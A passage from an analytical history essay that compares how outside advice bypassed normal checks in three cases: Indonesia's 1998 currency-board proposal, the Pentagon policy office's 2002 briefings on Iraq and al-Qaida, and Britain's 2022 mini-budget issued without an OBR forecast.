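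On 13 February Michel Camdessus, the head of the IMF, warned Suharto that Indonesia was close to breaking its agreement. President Bill Clinton telephoned Suharto the same day. The White House's memorandum of the call, *Telcon with Indonesian President Soeharto* (1998), records that Clinton had consulted the IMF and the G-7, a group of seven large rich economies, and feared that speculators would attack the board, drain the reserves and bring down the banks. Suharto agreed that there was "a great risk", but said that the rupiah had kept falling despite the IMF's reforms and asked what the alternative was. He told Clinton, "I will not insist on a currency board in Indonesia."

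Hanke writes that Clinton and Camdessus told Suharto "in no uncertain terms" to drop the plan or lose $43 billion in assistance. The memorandum records a milder warning from Clinton that a run on the board would complicate efforts to provide support. The Spokesman-Review reported that weekend that, according to White House officials, Clinton had stopped just short of threatening to cut off aid. The IMF was warning Suharto separately, so Clinton had little need to go further.

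The rupiah fell by as much as 24% on 16 February as the dispute became public, according to the Washington Times' *Indonesia resists U.S., IMF on plan to rescue economy* (1998). Clinton called again on 20 February. By then Suharto had put off the decision, but he described the idea as "still under study and scrutiny", according to the second White House memorandum, *Telcon with President Soeharto of Indonesia* (1998). Clinton offered credit for food and medicine, several billion dollars of trade insurance and guarantees from a group of countries, and a visit by former vice president Walter Mondale.

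In March the IMF held back a $3 billion instalment of its loan. Its officials then said they might support a currency board if Indonesia made steady progress on banking and other reforms over the next six months. On 10 April the government announced a new package of measures that did not mention the board (APSN, 1998). Suharto resigned in May, after deadly riots.

### Why Suharto dismissed the governor

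Suharto signed the decree dismissing Bank Indonesia's governor, Soedradjad Djiwandono, on 11 February, the day the newspaper headline about the currency board appeared. The decree, *Keputusan Presiden Republik Indonesia Nomor 39/M Tahun 1998* (1998), discharges Djiwandono "with honour" and gives no reason beyond the wish to replace him.

When the news came out, many people linked Djiwandono's removal to the dispute over the currency board. The Independent's *Indonesia sacks bank chief in currency row* quoted a currency strategist as saying that Suharto removed him because "he opposed the currency peg". The report described Djiwandono's successor, Sjahril Sabirin, as leaning towards a currency board.

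Djiwandono has a different explanation. Members of Suharto's family partly owned three of the 16 banks that the government had closed in November, and the family sued him and the finance minister. In *Hot money and cold sweat*, a review of the memoir, Srinivasa-Raghavan quotes Djiwandono's opinion that Suharto wanted to punish him for breaking an unwritten rule against embarrassing the family. Djiwandono is not certain. In *The Crisis and Me* (2015), the prologue to the memoir, which first appeared in 2005, he writes that the reasons "have remained a mystery".

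The trouble between Suharto and Djiwandono began before Hanke's visit. In December, analysts were already speculating that Suharto would not reappoint Djiwandono as governor, and they saw the removal of the four directors as a step towards curbing Djiwandono's influence. His term was due to end within weeks anyway, yet Suharto wanted Sabirin sworn in immediately, although Sabirin had asked for several days to return from Washington. The currency board could explain this haste, but the wish to punish Djiwandono publicly would explain it equally well.

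The connection is therefore plausible but unproven. The governor's dismissal probably made the lenders less willing to accept the plan. On 20 February Clinton told Suharto that "recent personnel and policy decisions" had made people abroad doubt Indonesia's commitment to reform.

### Would the board have worked?

Critics said that Indonesia had too few dollars. A *Financial Times* editorial, which McLeod quotes, called it nonsense to take comfort from reserves of $19 billion, triple the value of notes and coins, when bank deposits were far larger and the country owed foreigners $137 billion. McLeod replies that depositors cannot exchange their deposits directly at a currency board. Their banks have to pay them in base money, and the board needs dollars only to exchange for that money. He is right about the mechanism. If the newspaper used that week's exchange rate of about 7,000 rupiah to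 the dollar, the notes and coins would have been worth about $9 billion at a rate of 5,000, still less than half the reserves.

The objection about banks is harder to answer, because the rule that protects the board's dollars leaves the banks without a lender of last resort. By the end of January 1998, Bank Indonesia's emergency support to banks was nearly as large as base money, according to the IMF's evaluators. A currency board would have ended that support at once. According to an article from the Independent Institute, another American think tank, the IMF "has it backward" in asking for sound banks first, since the currency crisis had put the whole banking system in trouble. This view had some precedent. RFE/RL reported that the IMF itself acknowledged that the Baltic states with currency boards had survived significant banking problems. Still, the plan's defenders were relying on confidence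 to return in the first weeks, before the banks ran out of rupiah.

Many people also suspected that Suharto's family and friends would convert their money first. The fear made sense if the board set too strong a rate for the rupiah. 10 trillion rupiah would buy $1 billion at a market rate of 10,000 to the dollar, but $2 billion from a board selling dollars at 5,000. Those who converted first would gain most if the board then collapsed.

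Hanke strongly denies that he proposed such a rate. On 10 February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had recommended 5,500 in a paper for the government. He says there was no such paper, and the newspaper printed a correction four days later. In an earlier published version of his account, Hanke writes that he had not "proposed an exchange rate for the rupiah". But McLeod quotes an interview from 11 February in which Hanke said that, on a rough calculation, 5,000 "looked like a satisfactory number", though it was "not cut in stone". Hanke may never have made a formal recommendation, but he had publicly suggested a rate that valued the rupiah well above the market.

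In an interview published on 20 March he described a better method, which he had used in Bulgaria. The government would announce the board, let the currency float for 30 days and then fix whatever rate the market had reached. McLeod adds that the central bank would have to stay out of the currency market that month and keep base money constant, so that insiders could not buy its dollars cheaply. This answers most of the objection in theory, but it would have required Bank Indonesia to stop creating money for a month, and in the first quarter of 1998 base money grew by 32% when the IMF programme called for almost no growth. Pepinsky argues that currency boards inherit their credibility from the politicians who create them.

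McLeod sees the rupiah's rise in early February as a sign that the plan had merit. But traders who expect a government to sell dollars at 5,000 will buy rupiah at 10,000 even if they think the plan will fail within the year. The rupiah's price for delivery a year ahead also rose, which is better evidence because it suggests some traders expected the gains to last. McLeod accepts that the figures are hard to interpret because the government had guaranteed all bank liabilities on 26 January, just before the rise began.

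Hanke believes the opposition was political. He quotes Merton Miller, one of four Nobel laureates in economics who supported the plan, as saying that the Clinton administration feared the board would work and that "they would be stuck with Suharto". He also quotes Camdessus, who said on retiring that the IMF had "created the conditions that obliged President Suharto to leave his job". McLeod quotes more of the remark, in which Camdessus added that this "was not our intention". The IMF had supported currency boards in Bulgaria and Bosnia only months before, so it had no objection to them in principle. That is consistent with Hanke's theory, but also with critics' view that Indonesia's banks and politics made the country a bad candidate.

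Hanke, McLeod and the IMF's evaluators all describe a central bank that had lost control of the money supply, but they agree less about the remedy. McLeod thinks the IMF did too little about the problem at the time. On 23 March a new economic team began raising the central bank's main interest rate, from 22% to 45%. The rupiah strengthened from 9,750 to 7,500 by mid-April and stayed stronger than 8,000 until the riots in May. This suggests that Indonesia could steady its currency without a currency board, but also that no monetary policy could fully protect it from a political crisis. No one knows whether a board would have survived those riots.

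Insiders still benefited at public expense after Indonesia abandoned the plan. McLeod estimates that the bank rescue eventually cost Indonesians $40 to $50 billion, about half of one year's national income, and says the main beneficiaries were bank owners who never repaid what they had borrowed. Most of the larger owners were close to Suharto.

### The check from abroad

The governor of Bank Indonesia could object to the plan, but no law protected him if the president disliked the objection. Suharto dismissed him by a decree that cites the constitution and the central bank law of 1968. Custom had given him some security, because governments since 1983 had usually changed the governor and the cabinet together, but Suharto acted a month early. Replacing the central bank would presumably have required a new law, and parliament might have examined the plan then, but its leaders already supported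 it.

Hanke's advice therefore bypassed the officials who would normally have tested it. They knew about the plan and argued against it, but only after Suharto had heard the case for it at home. Clinton then gave him the case against it by telephone. Unlike Johnson in 2020, Suharto could not watch the two sides answer each other.

The IMF, the United States and the other G-7 governments were the effective check on the plan. Bisnis Indonesia's *Steve Hanke, CBS, and Suharto’s Weakening Grip Before the IMF* (2025) also credits IMF intervention with stopping it. Indonesian law gave these lenders no say in how the country managed its currency, but they could withhold money. Investors similarly needed no legal power to punish Britain's tax-cutting budget of September 2022. McLeod calls the threat to withhold money a bluff, because a currency board would not have needed the IMF's loan. But Suharto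 was also asking for help with food imports and trade credit, which a board could not supply.

The lenders were poor substitutes for a domestic check. They did not answer to Indonesians, and the IMF was judging a rival to its own programme, which had already gone badly wrong over the bank closures. They did at least force a delay, and they had to offer Suharto an alternative to the plan they wanted him to drop.

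After Suharto fell, his successor, B. J. Habibie, hurried through parliament a new central bank law that strengthened the governor's position. Under it, a governor leaves office early only by resigning, becoming incapacitated or being guilty of a crime, according to Euromoney's *Bouncing back from scandal*. A governor with that protection could have opposed the currency board without risking dismissal, though a president could still have ignored the objection.

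## Iraq, 2002-2003: an alternative route for intelligence

In the months before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, a few Defense Department officials gave the White House their own account of Iraq's links with al-Qaida, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their account was more alarming than that of the intelligence agencies. Unlike Steve Hanke, who had come to Suharto from an American university, these officials worked inside the government, and their superiors had ordered the work. They were still outside advisers, because judging intelligence was the agencies' job and the officials briefed the White House without the agencies' knowledge.

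### How intelligence normally reaches leaders

In 2002 more than a dozen American agencies collected or analysed intelligence. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, oversaw them and ran the largest civilian one, the CIA.

Suppose a foreign government passes on a tip that an Iraqi spy met a terrorist. The tip starts as a raw report, a record of what a source claims. Analysts ask how the source could know, whether the source's earlier tips were true, and whether other evidence, such as travel records, supports the claim. If the claim seems important, they put it in a finished report and explain how much to trust it.

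Analysts from other agencies read the draft of a major report and argue about it. Thomas Gimble, the Defense Department's acting Inspector General, or internal watchdog, described the process at a February 2007 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008). He told the senators that rival interpretations "stand or fall on their own merit" and that leaders should hear both sides if serious disagreement remains. Agencies often record such disagreements in a footnote. These disagreements are about what the evidence shows, whereas some American diplomats objected to the war itself.

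Analysts also disagree about how cautious to be. Carl Levin, the senior Democrat on the committee, had his staff investigate the prewar intelligence. His *Report of an Inquiry into the Alternative Analysis* (Levin 2004) describes a June 2002 report on Iraq and al-Qaida by Tenet's counterterrorism analysts. A senior CIA official had asked them to "lean far forward", so they used uncorroborated reports if the source seemed reliable. Two later reports, which the agencies wrote together, reached very similar conclusions. There had been contacts since the early 1990s, but each side was wary of the other, and the agencies had "no credible information" that Iraq knew about the September 11 attacks in advance.

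### Three people in the Pentagon

Douglas Feith ran the Pentagon's policy office, which advised Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld. The office read a great deal of intelligence from the intelligence agencies but was not one itself.

In January 2002 Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, asked Feith about links between Iraq and al-Qaida. A reply two days later described "few direct links" and some stronger indirect ones. That spring an analyst on loan to Feith from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) found a 1998 CIA report which mentioned that Osama bin Laden had received training from an Iraqi service. She asked for the details to go to all the agencies. By her account, a senior analyst on the military's Joint Staff called the information old and said that circulating it "would be playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz". The story comes from the Office of the Under Secretary of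 Defense for Policy's *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), a rebuttal of the Inspector General's draft. If it is accurate, Feith's staff had some reason to think politics was affecting the agencies' judgement too.

In July Wolfowitz ordered a briefing for Rumsfeld. Wolfowitz's special assistant prepared it with this analyst and a second analyst on loan from the DIA. They reread existing reports rather than collecting new intelligence, and they did not assume that Iraq's secular government and religious extremists would never work together. Many newspapers credited the work to the Office of Special Plans, another unit under Feith. The policy office denied this and quoted a footnote in the Inspector General's draft that supported its denial.

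### One briefing, three versions

The three briefed Rumsfeld on 8 August. Wolfowitz wrote to them that day, saying Rumsfeld was very impressed and wanted to explore their differences with the CIA. He added that the aim was "to scrub one another's arguments", not to reach a consensus, and suggested a session in which each side would make its case.

Feith took the briefing to Tenet at the CIA on 15 August. His staff had removed a slide headed "Fundamental Problems with How Intelligence Community is Assessing Information". The slide accused the agencies of demanding courtroom standards of proof, underestimating how hard Iraq and al-Qaida would try to hide a relationship, and assuming that the two would not cooperate. Feith later explained that its critical tone might have distracted from the discussion. Tenet called the briefing useful, but years later he told the Inspector General's staff that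 he had disagreed with it and was only trying to end the meeting politely.

Their staffs were franker. A DIA analyst had just gone through the 26 points underlying the briefing and disagreed with more than half. On 20 August two of the briefers joined analysts from several agencies to discuss a draft report on Iraq's support for terrorism. Levin's staff found that Feith's office asked for at least 32 changes and got 16, although the agencies' overall judgements stayed the same. The CIA offered to put the remaining disagreements in footnotes. One of the briefers, the analyst who had found the 1998 report, said she was "not wearing an intelligence hat", and they declined because they thought it improper for policy staff to add footnotes to an intelligence report.

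On 16 September the briefers presented at the White House at the request of Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser. Lewis Libby, Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff, attended at least part of the briefing. Feith was absent. His staff had put back the slide criticising the agencies but left out the objections they had heard on 20 August. Tenet did not know about this meeting until Levin raised it at a Senate hearing in February 2004.

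Levin counted more than 35 differences between the three versions, some of them only small changes in wording. The table shows the most important ones, mainly from the slides that the policy office quoted in its rebuttal.

| | Rumsfeld, 8 August | Tenet, 15 August | Hadley and Libby, 16 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide criticising the agencies | Included | Left out | Included |
| Alleged Prague meeting in a list of "known" contacts | Included | Included, according to the policy office | Included |
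| Separate slide on the Prague meeting | None | None | Added |
| Iraqi coordination with al-Qaida over September 11 | "One indication" | "One possible indication" | "Some indications of possible" coordination |

### The meeting in Prague

The last three rows of the table depend on a report from the Czech intelligence service, which had a source who claimed that Mohamed Atta, the lead hijacker, met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague in April 2001. If the claim was true, Iraq might have had a part in the attacks.

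According to the policy office, all three versions had a slide headed "Summary of Known Iraq-al Qaida Contacts", which stated without qualification that the two men met. Levin wrote that Tenet's version left out the slide calling the meeting "known". He may have confused the summary slide with the separate one on Prague, which the policy office says did not exist until September. The Prague slide was worded more carefully, stating that Atta "reportedly" held meetings and mentioning conflicting press reports.

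The CIA had already described the reporting on the meeting as contradictory in June 2002, and in July the DIA pointed to significant gaps in the information. Gimble told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the agencies agreed that nobody could verify the meeting, and that it was later proved not to have happened. In its defence, the policy office wrote that the Czech service still stood by its report in August 2002. That would justify calling the meeting possible, but not listing it among known contacts or changing "one" indication to "some" when, as the office itself later explained, the item rested on the Czech report.

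### What the Inspector General found

Levin and Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, both wanted to know whether the policy office had acted improperly, though Roberts said he had seen no credible evidence that it had. The Department of Defense Inspector General's staff interviewed 72 people over a year for the *Review of Pre-Iraqi War Activities*, which was classified when it came out on 9 February 2007. The department later declassified most of it at Levin's request, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

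The Inspector General found that the office's activities were legal and that Rumsfeld or Wolfowitz had authorised them. But he found some of them inappropriate, because the assessments "did not clearly show the variance with the consensus" of the intelligence agencies and in some cases looked like intelligence products. In a news story, *IG Report* (2007), the Pentagon softened this finding to "may have been inappropriate".

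Gimble thought alternative analysis could be useful and took no position on which side had read the evidence correctly. He also reported no sign that anyone had pressured Feith's staff to reach a particular conclusion. The judgement that the office was "predisposed" to find a significant relationship was Levin's, not the Inspector General's.

The finding depends heavily on slides. Gimble's staff never interviewed Hadley or Libby and had no record of what the briefers said aloud, as Republican senators pointed out. The briefers might have explained the agencies' view without writing it down, but Gimble later told the committee in writing that nothing in his staff's interviews with the briefers suggested they had.

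The briefers could easily have done what the Inspector General wanted by writing, for example, "A Czech source reports that Atta met an Iraqi officer in Prague. The CIA finds the reporting contradictory, but we give it more weight for the following reasons." Hadley would then have known what to ask Tenet.

### The policy office's reply

Fox News' *Pentagon Defends Pre-Iraq War Intelligence* reported that Feith called it "bizarre" to find the work inappropriate but not unauthorised. The detailed reply came from Feith's successor, Eric Edelman. The Washington Times (2007) reported that Edelman's reply appeared as an appendix to the Inspector General's report.

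Edelman argued that the briefing was a criticism of intelligence, which policymakers are entitled to make, and not itself intelligence. If a policy office needed the agencies' approval to question them, the agencies' mistakes would go unchallenged. A unanimous 2004 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee gave him some support, finding that policymakers' questions had improved the CIA's work. Some analysts told the committee that the questions had led them to information they had overlooked.

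Edelman also disputed the size of the disagreement. In October 2002 Tenet had told Congress of "solid reporting of senior level contacts" going back a decade, and of reports that Iraq had trained al-Qaida members to use poisons and gases. Tenet's statements support Edelman's point about contacts and training, but not the briefing's suggestion that Iraq might have helped with the September 11 attacks.

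On the missing consensus, Edelman replied that it was "inescapably obvious" to senior officials that the briefing differed from the agencies' view. He argued that Hadley and Libby received the agencies' reports, and that nobody would show them a slide on the agencies' "fundamental problems" if everyone agreed. But officials could know that the two groups disagreed without knowing where or why. Hadley could not have learned from the slides that a DIA analyst had rejected more than half of the underlying points a month earlier.

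Cheney's remarks gave some reason to doubt that senior officials always saw the difference. In January 2004 he recommended a magazine article as "your best source of information" on Iraq and al-Qaida. The article drew on a leaked summary that Feith had sent to senators the previous October. Cheney called the summary an assessment. The CIA had already asked Feith to correct it. In one passage, the agency wanted him to delete the words "from a well placed source" because the source was third-hand and the information had come through a foreign government.

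Edelman's strongest argument concerns the two DIA policies that Gimble's draft cited on how analysts should register dissent. These policies were internal and gave a policy office no procedure to follow. The draft also recommended that whenever the policy office disagreed with the agencies' consensus, it state that consensus and its reasons for differing. Edelman objected that this would force the office to check every paper with the agencies. Gimble's final report made no recommendations, on the grounds that new senior intelligence posts had made a repetition less likely. So when an office outside the agencies wrote an alternative analysis, professional custom rather than a rule required it to show where the analysis departed from the consensus, and the episode did not change that.

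The checks came too late to affect the decision to invade. Tenet could have responded to the briefing in September 2002 if he had known about it. Congress learned about the briefing almost a year after the invasion.

The briefing's influence is hard to judge. Levin showed that several claims by the president and vice president were closer to Feith's view than to the agencies', but some senior officials had suspected Iraq from the start. Days after the September 11 attacks, Wolfowitz had argued to Rumsfeld that the odds of Iraqi involvement were well above one in ten. The briefing may have persuaded nobody and only given people who already believed in the link a reason to discount the agencies.

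### The Iraqi National Congress

Feith's staff worked with reports that the agencies already had. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi, supplied new reports, and it openly wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the United States Government's Relationship with the Iraqi National Congress*, dated June 2008, describes how the State Department paid the group from March 2001 to collect information inside Iraq. The group also introduced defectors to American intelligence. In July 2002 the State Department decided to stop paying because it could not justify the expense. The Pentagon then took over the programme because, according to a senior defence official, Hadley did not want to lose one of the few sources on Iraq when war was possible. The CIA had warned the Pentagon that hostile intelligence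 services might have penetrated the group.

Official reviews disagree about how much the Iraqi National Congress's information mattered. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that sources connected with the group had a minimal effect on the agencies' prewar assessments. The commission also found no link between the group and the defector known as Curveball, whose invented stories about mobile germ-weapons laboratories did far more damage. But the Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2006 that the agencies had used false information from the group's sources to support key judgements and had distributed it widely.

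The case of one defector shows how both conclusions can be partly true. He came through the Iraqi National Congress and, though not the main source, appeared to corroborate Curveball's false story. Unlike the Pentagon briefing, his information went through the official system. The DIA warned in May 2002 that he was making things up, but it did not withdraw his original report, and other analysts went on using it.

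### Team B, and the agencies' own mistake

Wolfowitz had taken part in an earlier challenge to the CIA. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts compete with its analysts in assessing the Soviet Union. He gave both sides the same secret intelligence, and they met to argue over their drafts. The historian Richard Pipes led the best-known outside panel, called Team B, and Wolfowitz was one of its advisers. Team B wrote its own report, so nobody could mistake its view for the CIA's. The procedure was better than in 2002, but the alternative analysis was still poor. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had fewer than half that many. When the panel found no evidence of a new system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviet Union might have one that nobody had noticed. The Pentagon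 slide of 2002 used similar reasoning: "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, later concluded in a history published by the CIA that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong.

The agencies were closer to the truth than their critics about Iraq's relationship with al-Qaida. The official commission on the September 11 attacks found no evidence of a "collaborative operational relationship" between the two. But the agencies were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons. Their joint estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme after the invasion. Levin quotes the Senate Intelligence Committee, which described the agencies' work on weapons as "a hypothesis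 in search of evidence", and thinks the description applies equally to Feith's office.

A president who had ignored Feith's staff and followed the agencies would therefore have rejected the link with al-Qaida but still believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Recording disagreement did not prevent that mistake either. The State Department's intelligence bureau correctly dissented on the nuclear programme in the October estimate, but the majority view prevailed.

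## Britain, September 2022: a budget without the official forecast

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, Britain's new chancellor (finance minister), announced the country's biggest tax cuts in fifty years without the independent forecast that normally accompanies a budget. Government bond prices fell so fast that the Bank of England began buying bonds five days later. Within a month the prime minister, Liz Truss, had sacked Kwarteng and then resigned.

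Truss could turn to outside economists, as Suharto did in 1998. Those whose advice is best documented liked her aims but warned her about the markets. Treasury officials gave ministers a similar warning.

### Two tests of a budget

Treasury officials work out what each tax or spending measure will cost, how it might affect the economy and how the government will borrow the money. They work for the chancellor and give their advice in private. They can object formally to a minister's spending, but that procedure was not designed for tax cuts.

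The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), set up in 2010, is independent and publishes its work. It checks the Treasury's costings and then forecasts growth, inflation and borrowing with the new measures included. The forecast shows whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules, the limits it has set itself on debt and borrowing.

In 2022 the law required the Office for Budget Responsibility to produce at least two forecasts each financial year, one of them for the Budget, and let the chancellor choose the dates. Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng called his September statement a "Growth Plan" rather than a Budget, so a forecast was customary but not legally required. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, called the statement "a Budget in all but name".

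### Seventeen days

The OBR had prepared for an early budget. According to its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2022), it started work on a forecast on 29 July, with the Treasury's agreement, so that the next prime minister and chancellor would have an up-to-date picture. It sent Kwarteng a draft on 6 September, his first day as chancellor, and offered to add his new policies and publish the result with his statement if his officials described the main measures in time.

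The OBR's chair released the draft the following July, after the Information Commissioner ruled that the public interest required its release (Hughes 2023). The draft predicted a year-long recession. The government had promised that debt would be falling as a share of national income by 2025-26, and the OBR expected it to keep that promise with £27.2 billion to spare, or only £8.8 billion using the latest energy prices and interest rates. The draft included none of Kwarteng's tax cuts, which were larger than either margin.

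Two days later Tom Scholar, the Treasury's permanent secretary (its most senior official), left because Kwarteng did not want him to continue. Beth Russell and Cat Little learned of his departure that same day and ran the department until his successor, James Bowler, arrived on 10 October. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), Bowler told MPs that the departure "was not normal".

Russell said that officials had still advised ministers in the normal way, warning them about the risks of borrowing so much and telling them that the package was larger than investors expected. Speaking from memory, she said investors had expected £25 to £30 billion of tax cuts and other loosening, while the eventual package was around £45 billion. On her account, Kwarteng received the Treasury's advice and overruled it. But Russell was defending her own department's work, and it is hard to know whether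 Scholar's removal made officials press their case less firmly.

Kwarteng bypassed the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Before his statement, the Treasury said it would keep to the legal minimum of two forecasts a year, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury refuses to publish OBR forecast alongside emergency mini-budget*. The OBR normally wants ten weeks' notice, but it had previously produced less detailed forecasts more quickly. Kwarteng formally requested a forecast on 26 September, three days after his statement. He argued in a letter to MPs (HM Treasury, *Growth Plan and OBR Forecast*, 2022) that publishing the OBR's draft forecast would be wrong because it left out his measures. The draft did omit them, but the OBR had offered to include them.

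The Bank of England knew a statement was coming but not everything it would contain. Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor, told MPs that parts were "a surprise on the day", as *The Bank of England were not briefed prior to the mini-budget* reports. He added that the Bank does not advise on tax and spending, but would have discussed the likely market reaction if ministers had asked.

### What the outside economists advised

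On 3 September, before Truss took office, she and Kwarteng met the economists Gerard Lyons, Julian Jessop and Andrew Lilico at Chevening, a country house that she used as foreign secretary. Lyons and Jessop had written a paper for the meeting. They supported tax cuts and wanted the new government to act quickly, but they told Truss that the markets were nervous and that "a market crash is possible" if she handled the first announcements badly. The Guardian's *Liz Truss ignored economists' stark warnings over mini-budget* (2022) quotes the paper at length.

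Lyons, a senior fellow at the think tank Policy Exchange, sent Kwarteng another note after reading in a newspaper that the statement would also cut stamp duty, the tax on buying a home. Kwarteng later said he could not remember a warning from Lyons that markets would not tolerate unfunded tax cuts. "I was very clear," Lyons replied, according to LBC's *PM's economic adviser insists he warned her on mini-budget* (2022). Charles Read, an economic historian, also sent Kwarteng a paper on 8 September. History & Policy, a network that publishes his work, says he warned in it that budget measures could cause a financial crisis by pushing up interest rates too quickly.

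HuffPost's *Mini-Budget Gets A Pounding* reported that several right-wing think tanks welcomed the package once it was public, but their support does not show that they designed it. Jessop (2022) recalls in *Liz Truss* that the Chevening meeting was his last contact with either politician. No follow-up meeting took place, and outsiders cannot sit in on budget decisions because the information could move markets. Civil Service World's *Treasury perm sec James Bowler* attributes much of the plan to Truss herself.

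Access therefore mattered less here than it had in Jakarta. Lyons and Jessop got their advice to the future prime minister before her chancellor received the OBR's draft, and she seems to have given more weight to their encouragement than to the conditions they attached.

### From the tax cuts to the Bank's rescue

Kwarteng cancelled a planned rise in corporation tax, at a cost of about £15 billion a year, and reversed an increase in National Insurance, a tax on earnings, at a cost of about £16 billion. Investors already expected both. He also brought forward a cut in the basic rate of income tax, reduced stamp duty and abolished the 45% rate on incomes above £150,000. The IFS put the cost of the tax cuts at almost £45 billion a year, on top of £60 billion over six months to hold down energy bills.

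The government would have to borrow the money by selling bonds, known as gilts. A gilt makes fixed payments, so when its price falls, its yield (the return to a new buyer) rises. Changes in yield are measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A rise of 100 basis points cuts the price of a 20-year gilt by about 20%. Cunliffe (2022) described the next few days in a letter to MPs.

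| Date | What happened | Yield on long-term gilts |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 22 September | The Bank announces its interest rate decision and confirms plans to sell gilts | Up about 20 basis points |
| Friday 23 September | Kwarteng's statement | Up 30 |
| Monday 26 September | First trading day after Kwarteng promises more tax cuts; the pound hits a record low | Up about 50 |
| Tuesday 27 September | Fund managers warn the Bank that several pension investment funds are close to collapse | Down 20 in the morning, then up 67 by evening |
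| Wednesday 28 September | The Bank announces that it will buy gilts | Down more than 100 |

Before that week, the largest one-day rise in the 30-year yield since 2000 had been 29 basis points.

Bank staff designed the rescue overnight on 27 September. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended action the next morning, and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses. The Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts on each of 13 working days, a ceiling of £65 billion. It bought only £19.3 billion, because it accepted only relatively distressed prices, and had sold all those gilts by 12 January 2023 (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023, *Financial stability buy/sell tools*). The Bank had put an emergency decision to its own committee within a day, while Kwarteng had 17 days to take up the OBR's offer.

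The government soon abandoned most of the tax cuts. On 3 October, Kwarteng dropped the plan to abolish the 45% income tax rate. Truss dismissed him on 14 October and restored the corporation tax rise, and on 17 October his successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of what remained. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. The OBR's forecast appeared on 17 November, with Hunt's first full statement. Investors had forced the government to retreat, much as the IMF and Western governments had in Indonesia, but the investors had no plan and were only trying to avoid losses.

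### How pension funds became forced sellers

Many British employers have promised their staff pensions of a set amount. When long-term interest rates fall, a pension scheme needs more money today to pay the same pension in 2050. Long-term gilts (UK government bonds) protect the scheme because they gain value as rates fall. Schemes also invest in shares and other assets that may earn more, so many borrow through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds to hold both.

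*What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives the example of a scheme that has £100 and wants £150 of gilts.

1. The scheme puts £30 into an LDI fund and keeps £70 in other assets. The fund borrows £120 and buys gilts for £150, which serve as security for the loan.
2. Gilt prices fall by 20%. The gilts are now worth £120, exactly what the fund owes, and its £30 cushion has gone.
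3. The lenders want more security. The scheme still has £70, but its trustees may have to approve a transfer. In a pooled fund, which invests for many schemes at once, many sets of trustees may have to act.
4. If the money is late, the fund sells gilts to repay its debt.
5. The sales push prices down further, which wears away the cushions of other LDI funds, and they have to sell too.

The example exaggerates the borrowing to make the arithmetic clear. The fund in it holds gilts worth five times its capital, whereas LDI funds as a whole began September with assets worth less than twice their capital. The ratio of assets to capital reached 2.7 in the week of the mini-budget.

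Higher interest rates also reduced the cost of a scheme's future pensions, so the scheme could be better off overall while its LDI fund ran out of money. It had enough assets but could not move them into the fund quickly enough. On the Monday evening, fund managers' warnings implied extra sales of at least £50 billion in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day.

Pinter and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Bank, estimated how much the forced sales lowered gilt prices. They compared gilts with similar repayment dates that LDI funds held in different amounts. News about government borrowing should affect such gilts about equally, so any extra fall in the heavily held ones probably came from LDI funds' selling. At its peak, the extra fall was about 7%, roughly half of the total fall in gilt prices. They treat this as a lower bound because forced sales may also have lowered the prices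 of gilts that LDI funds held less of.

They call the mini-budget only the "likely" cause of the other half. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of the tax cuts from that of other news that affected all gilts. One possible example is the Bank of England's plan to reduce its gilt holdings by £80 billion over a year, which it confirmed in *Asset Purchase Facility* (2022) the day before the statement.

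### Truss's defence, and the missing forecast

Truss wrote in the *Sunday Telegraph* in February 2023 that Treasury officials had never mentioned LDI funds to her or Kwarteng while the two were preparing the mini-budget. She has since blamed the Bank for much of the crisis.

She has a point about the pension funds. In 2018 the Bank identified LDI borrowing as something to monitor, but when it tested whether pension schemes could meet sudden demands for cash, it assumed interest rates would rise by at most 100 basis points. According to Cunliffe's letter, LDI managers first raised concerns on 23 September, the day of the statement. The Bank did not regulate the funds directly, and officials could hardly have warned ministers about a danger they had not foreseen.

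But ministers could have known that gilts might fall without knowing about LDI funds. Treasury officials, Lyons, Jessop and Read had all mentioned the risk of a bad reaction in some form. The research on forced selling also does not mean that the mini-budget was only half to blame. The funds sold because prices were already falling, so whatever began the fall also caused the sales. The same mistake would have done much less damage if the pension system had been sturdier.

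An OBR forecast may have made little difference. Investors already had bad news about the public finances. Before the statement, the IFS had published a forecast, made with the bank Citi, that showed the government missing its fiscal rules. Investors also knew that the OBR would not be publishing. Jessop does not count the missing forecast as the mistake, and thinks that "the unexpected extras" and Kwarteng's promise of more tax cuts frightened investors. Lyons likewise said the promise finally set off the sell-off. An OBR forecast would not have predicted the sell-off, because the OBR takes its interest rates from market prices before a budget. Its September draft assumed a yield of 2% on ten-year gilts.

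The Institute for Government's *Kwarteng and Truss show the perils of disregarding economic institutions* is harsher, pointing out that investors judged the government's refusal to involve these institutions a bad mistake. The missing forecast probably made investors trust the government less, but nobody has measured by how much, and the evidence does not show that it caused the crisis.

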